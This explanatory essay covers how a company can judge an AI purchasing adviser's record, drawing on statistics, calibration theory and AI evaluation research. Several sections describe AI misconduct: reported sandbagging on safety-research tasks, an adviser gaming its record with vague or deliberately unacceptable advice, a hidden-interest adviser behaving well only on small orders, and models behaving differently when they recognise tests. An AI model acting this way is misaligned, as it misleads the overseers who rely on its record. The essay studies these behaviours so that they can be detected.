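Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to rely on algorithms, especially after seeing them make a mistake. According to *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), earlier research suggests that people readily blame an algorithm for an error, and may blame it more than they would blame a person for the same error. But in the paper's own studies, when a human and an AI shared responsibility, people shifted it towards the human. These findings are compatible because the earlier research concerns how harshly people judge an AI compared with a person, while the paper's studies concern how people divide blame between two members of a team.

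Whether advice came from a human or an AI seems to make little difference to blame once a person has acted on it. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that when people followed selfish advice, slightly more responsibility shifted to a human adviser than to an AI one, with average scores of 37.8 and 35.7. Two points is a tiny gap given how much individual scores varied. The gap was similar for unselfish advice, and there was no significant difference when people defied the advice. People also did not punish a decision-maker less for following a human than for following an AI.

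Fear of blame can make people either more or less likely to follow advice. A judge may follow a risk score to avoid criticism for overruling it, but a clinician who fears criticism for relying on a computer has a reason to ignore its advice.

### "My advice was not followed"

In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost more than $2 billion to unauthorised trading. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its risk systems, and the chief executive and the two heads of its global equities team resigned. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) asks whether people should always resign in such cases, given that many warning systems are unreliable and anti-fraud systems produce too many false alarms. If a system gives 1,000 warnings a year and one is about a real fraud, a manager who ignores that one may have made a reasonable decision.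 To judge the system, the bank would need to consider the other 999 warnings as well as the one that was ignored.

When a purchase fails, the developer of an AI adviser may defend the adviser by saying that the buyer ignored its advice. If that is true, the failure shouldn't count for or against the adviser's choice of supplier.

The purchase log shows that the defence can be very misleading when a developer uses it only for failures. Buyers ignored the advice in 500 purchases, of which 210 failed. Suppose the buyers had no hidden reasons for ignoring it, and that one supplier's success on an order is unrelated to whether the other would have succeeded. The recommended supplier would then have succeeded in 129 of the 210 purchases that failed (90% of the 10 routine ones and 60% of the 200 unusual ones). It would also have failed in 89 of the 290 that succeeded (10% of the 90 routine ones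 and 40% of the 200 unusual ones), so following the advice would have produced a net gain of 40 successful purchases. A developer who mentions only the 129 exaggerates the benefit of the advice by a factor of more than three.

A fair defence therefore needs a record, made before the outcome was known, of what the adviser recommended and what would count as following it. Otherwise the developer can always find a departure from the advice, such as an order that went to the right supplier a day late. The developer must also apply the same rule to successes, and take no credit for deliveries that went well after buyers rejected the advice.

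Evidence from similar cases should also show that following the advice would have helped. For routine purchases it doesn't, because both suppliers succeed 90% of the time, so the developer can't blame a failed order for printer paper on the buyer's choice of supplier. For unusual purchases, the 60% success rate gives the defence some support, if the orders where buyers followed the advice were similar to those where they didn't.

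Even with a fair defence, the adviser is still responsible for its forecasts about what people did instead. If it had given the other supplier a 20% chance of success on unusual orders, it would have expected 80 successes in the 400 where buyers ignored its recommendation, but there were 200. The company could hold that error against the adviser even though nobody took its advice on those orders.

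The defence is also relevant only if the company wants to know the treatment value, which assumes that buyers carry out every recommendation. The recommendation value already counts their refusals as part of the result.

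## Does a good record carry over to a new model or to higher stakes?

Suppose the director tests the adviser, likes the results and lets it place orders by itself. Two months later, the developer replaces the language model inside it. The adviser's name and screen are the same, but the good results came from a different system.

### What has to stay the same

Shimizu and colleagues state the usual condition for using off-policy estimates to predict future results. Two probabilities must stay the same: p(x), the chance that a case is of kind x, and p(r | x, a), the chance of result r if somebody takes action a in such a case. If people can overrule the adviser, three other things must also stay the same: the model, its aims, and how people decide when to follow it.

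A change in the mix of cases is the easiest to allow for. Half of the purchases in the log were unusual. If that share rises to 80%, always following the adviser will succeed 66% of the time instead of 75%, even if the adviser and suppliers are no worse. But the gain over the buyers' actual results will grow from 4 points to 6.4, because it all comes from unusual purchases. The company should keep separate figures for each kind of purchase and combine them again when the mix changes.

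This works only for kinds of purchase that are recorded separately in the log. A model's performance can depend on unexpected details, such as a task's stated purpose. thezvi's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on coding tasks described as safety research, compared with 16% on matched tasks described as work on AI capabilities, for reasons that remain unclear.

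New buyers can also change the results. Suppose the present buyers retire and their replacements follow 80% of the unusual recommendations instead of 20%. If the old buyers had no good reasons for their overrides, the overall success rate will rise from 71% to 74%. But if they were catching bad recommendations, and the recommended supplier would have succeeded in only 47.5% of the unusual orders where they overrode the advice, the rate will fall to about 70%.

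The adviser's aims can change without any loss of skill. If the developer starts taking commission from a supplier, the adviser may predict deliveries as well as before but recommend that supplier even when those predictions favor another.

### A new version every few months

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the language model's tests, came out on 24 July. The *System Card* (2026) for its upgrade, Claude Opus 5.5, followed 60 days later, on 22 September. If the purchasing company spreads its 1,000 purchases over a year, it makes about 164 in 60 days, and only 16 of those are unusual purchases in which buyers follow the advice. If a specially made part takes three months to arrive, the developer may have replaced the model before the company sees any results.

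A new version may not behave like the old one. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI researchers estimated how often a new model would misbehave, both from the old model's rate and by running the new model in simulated use before its release. For types of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common in real use, the simulation gave the better estimate in 8 of 11 comparisons.

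A trial of an old model can still provide some evidence about a new one. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, consider programs that alert clinicians to patients who may be about to fall ill. When a new program gives the same output as the old one, the trial has already shown roughly what happens next. The result could differ because clinicians may respond more readily to a program that is seldom wrong.

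Chen and Oberst make four main assumptions:

- The trial assigns programs at random, and a program affects patients only through its output and its overall performance, which a single number such as accuracy can capture.
- For the same output, a program with better performance never leads to a worse outcome.
- A neutral output, such as no alert, has the same effect whichever program gives it.
- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum.

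Their simulated example has four equally large groups of patients, here called A to D. Group A is the most likely to develop the disease. The trial compares no alerts with two old programs. The table gives the results calculated from their figures, without chance error.

| Program | Alerts for | Accuracy | Patients who survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | nobody | – | 30% |
| Old program 1 | B | 42.5% | 44% |
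| Old program 2 | C and D | 37.5% | 57% |
| New program 1 | B, C and D | 47.5% | 70% to 82.5% |
| New program 2 | A and B | 62.5% | 36% to 62.5% |

New program 1 gives no alerts for group A, and the trial shows that 30% of those patients survive without one. For group B, alerts from the first old program led to 94% survival. The new program is more accurate, so survival with its alerts should be between 94% and 100%. The same reasoning gives minimums of 84% for group C and 74% for group D. Averaging the four groups puts overall survival between 70% and 82.5%, so we can conclude without a new trial that this program beats both old ones.

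New program 2 gives alerts for group A, which neither old program did. Survival in that group could be anything from 0% to 100%, and this alone makes the overall range 25 points wide. The second old program's 57% is inside the range, so the trial can't show which of the two is better. In the simulation the true figure is 48%. New program 2 is the most accurate at predicting the disease, but half its alerts are for very sick patients, who benefit little from them. Chen and Oberst suggest that clinicians may already be watching such patients closely.

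A trial with two or more programs can expose a false assumption. If two programs gave the same output for some patients, and those patients did worse with the more accurate program, the second assumption is wrong. Chen and Oberst therefore recommend including several programs that differ in their outputs and performance. They admit that one number may not describe performance adequately, since a new version can be better on average but worse for some groups.

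For the purchasing company, the range would usually be too wide. In the invented trial, showing the advice raised the success rate by 0.5 points. If a new version recommends a different supplier in 5% of purchases, the range is at least 5 points wide, because nobody in the trial saw the new recommendation for those purchases. If the new version is also more accurate than the old one, the upper limit is 100% even where the two agree, because the trial didn't measure how much more readily buyers would follow it.

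The director's question about letting the adviser order by itself is easier to answer, because a supplier's chance of delivering doesn't depend on which program recommended it. The company can run the new version on the saved files from old orders and reweight the logged outcomes.

### What 300 clean recommendations show

Some failures are too rare to appear in a short record. A faulty valve might flood the factory, for example. If each recommendation has a chance p of causing such a disaster, and the cases are independent, the chance of none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

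(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 recommendations without a disaster, the upper limit is 1%. Lowering it to 0.01% would take 30,000 recommendations without a disaster.

The limit is not a best guess, because a clean record is more likely when the risk is lower. An adviser that causes a disaster once in 100 recommendations has a 5% chance of getting through 300 without one, while an adviser that causes one in 1,000 has a 74% chance. The clean record is therefore about 15 times as likely with the safer adviser. But a 1% risk can matter a great deal. If a successful delivery is worth £1,000, using the recommended supplier for an unusual order gains £100 on average. An extra 1% chance of a £10,000 flood would cancel that gain.

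Only recommendations that somebody carried out count towards n, the number of cases in the record. Suppose buyers followed the adviser in 500 purchases and none ended in disaster. The 95% upper limit on the disaster rate is then about 3/500, or 0.6%. But if 400 of those purchases were for routine items like printer paper, n for unusual purchases is only 100 and the limit is 3%. At that rate, 500 unusual orders placed by the adviser alone would lead to about 15 disasters.

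The cases must also be independent. If 300 valves came from the same batch and one hidden flaw would have ruined them all, their good performance counts as little more than one success. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns more broadly that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Small orders and large ones

A man borrows £10 from a neighbour every week and always pays it back. Then he borrows £10,000 and disappears. The small repayments were very little evidence that he would repay the large loan, because an honest man and a patient thief would both have made them.

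An adviser with a hidden interest could behave in the same way. Suppose its developer earns £50,000 from its contract with the company and would lose the contract if anyone caught the adviser favouring a supplier. A secret commission of £5 on a box of bolts isn't worth the risk, but a commission of £200,000 on a new production line might be. An honest adviser and a corrupt one would then give the same advice about bolts, so the likelihood ratio for each recommendation is 1. The combined ratio for 10,000 of them is also 1, so the director has learned nothing about which kind of adviser she has.

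A record on small orders can mislead even if the adviser is honest. A supplier that delivers ten bolts on time may not have the machines to deliver ten million. Buyers might also check a large order more carefully and catch mistakes they would have missed in a small one, which would make the advice safer than its record suggests. Either way, the company needs evidence from large orders, such as past ones whose outcomes it knows.

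### Passing a test without knowing anything

Some tests are easier to pass than they look, even when every outcome is recorded. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can become well calibrated in the long run, whatever the outcomes, by choosing some forecasts at random.

Suppose an adviser forecasts each delivery's chance of success in whole percentages. Deliveries it put at 60% have had three more successes than the forecasts implied, and those it put at 61% have had three fewer. For the next delivery, it tosses a coin to choose between 60% and 61%.

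| | Coin picks 60% | Coin picks 61% |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery succeeds | Error grows by 0.40 | Error shrinks by 0.39 |
| Delivery fails | Error shrinks by 0.60 | Error grows by 0.61 |

The two possible changes almost cancel out whether or not the delivery succeeds. If the adviser keeps doing this, its errors grow much more slowly than its number of forecasts. When the two errors differ in size, it uses a weighted coin. If one percentage already has an accurate record, the adviser uses that one. Otherwise, it can always find a suitable pair of neighbouring percentages. The method needs only the adviser's past scores, but it fails if the outcome depends on how the coin lands.

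Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem goes well beyond calibration. His result covers any test that uses a limited number of forecasts and that someone who knows the true probabilities would probably pass. Imagine a game in which an opponent sets the probabilities of events and the forecaster tries to pass the test. If the opponent had to reveal the probabilities first, the forecaster could report them and pass, say, 95% of the time. By the minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, the forecaster can do just as well without seeing them by choosing at random among strategies in the right proportions. The forecaster has to know the test, however, and the proof shows only that a winning strategy exists. Such a strategy may be very hard to compute.

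A contest between two forecasters is harder to cheat. Take the probability that each gave to the whole series of outcomes, and divide the second forecaster's by the first's. If the first knows the true probabilities P and the second uses any other forecasts Q, the average of this ratio is

Σ P × (Q / P) = Σ Q ≤ 1,

where Σ adds up over every series that could happen. A positive quantity with an average of at most 1 can reach 20 no more than one time in 20. An ignorant forecaster therefore has at most a 5% chance of finishing ahead by a factor of 20, and tossing coins doesn't help.

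The likelihood ratio of 7.5 from the 100 unusual purchases is a lead of this kind, held by a forecaster who always said 60% over one who always said 50%. If the true probability were 50%, a lead that large could still happen up to 13% of the time. A contest also shows only which forecaster is better, and the better of two ignorant forecasters may still be useless. Both must also forecast the same events, and their advice must not be able to affect those events.

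### Advice that protects the record

An adviser could game its record, or be designed to, by giving vague advice that helps no one, such as "choose a reliable supplier with spare capacity". If the order succeeded, it could be claimed that the buyer followed the advice, and if it failed, that the buyer misunderstood it. The company could check for this by asking two people who don't know the outcome to read each piece of advice and name the supplier it recommends. If they often disagree, the advice is too vague to score.

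An adviser can also look good by giving advice only when success is likely. If the adviser in the log had given no advice on unusual purchases, its followed advice would have succeeded 90% of the time instead of 84%. But that advice would have been worthless, because the other supplier also succeeds in 90% of routine purchases. The company can guard against this by counting the orders on which the adviser gave no advice and comparing the two suppliers on the rest. It should include cost in the comparison, since an adviser could look good by always recommending a supplier that rarely fails but charges three times as much.

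The adviser could also improve its record by making risky recommendations that nobody will accept. Suppose it could predict 20 of the 40 failures among the unusual purchases where buyers followed its advice. For those orders, it instead recommends a supplier that demands payment a year in advance. Buyers refuse, so the 20 failures no longer count in its record. Its success rate on followed advice rises to 420 out of 480, or 87.5%, although it hasn't saved any deliveries.

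Low adherence on difficult orders doesn't prove that an adviser is doing this. Buyers followed only 20% of the unusual recommendations in the log, and they might treat an honest adviser the same way. Carrying out a random sample of refused recommendations would be a better check, as would asking experienced buyers whether anyone could reasonably have accepted them. Judging the adviser by the results of all purchases, including those where buyers refused its advice, would remove the reward for being ignored.

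### Models that recognise tests

If the company tests an adviser on invented orders, the adviser may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied the internal activity of six language models as they read prompts from tests and from ordinary use. For every model, a simple classifier using this activity correctly identified which of two prompts came from a test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

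Recognising a test sometimes changes what a model does. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, describes an experiment that removed a model's reasoning about being in a test. The model then acted covertly more often. Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal signals linked to evaluation awareness. thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, but had little effect on other tests. Anthropic noted that suspecting a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the suspicion would help in real use too.

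Models can also behave worse in a test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

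The models' success seems to have depended most on what they thought the test was for. Infobae reports that they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, and in 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Other differences between the attempts could explain that gap, so Hsu and Arnesen ran an experiment. Telling models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved their success rates substantially in opposite directions. The test matched real situations only approximately, and six models from one developer are a small sample.

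AI models seem to be increasingly aware when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that this awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Another AI model judged the transcripts, and cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse. GPT-6 Astra also mentioned being tested much more often than its predecessor did. Transformer quotes Apollo Research's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of Astra "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment".

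Nearly all this evidence comes from tests of whether models follow rules or misbehave. It doesn't show that they give better advice when they think it's being graded, or that they hide bad advice from testers. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that the results of OpenAI's own tests could be too high or too low, and the same could be true of an adviser's test score. An adviser might recommend the most expensive supplier every time because it thinks the test is about caution, or the cheapest because it thinks the test is about saving money.

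Records of real purchases are less exposed to this problem, because there is usually no test to recognise. When the company has to test a new version in advance, it can use real files from old orders instead of inventing them. In the OpenAI study of simulated use, models thought they were being tested about as often in the simulation as in real use. Small errors, such as a stock system that reports two different figures for the same part, can still reveal a simulation. The company could also give the adviser the same old orders several times, stating a different purpose each time. If the recommended supplier changes with the purpose, the test score is a poor guide to what the adviser will recommend on a real order.
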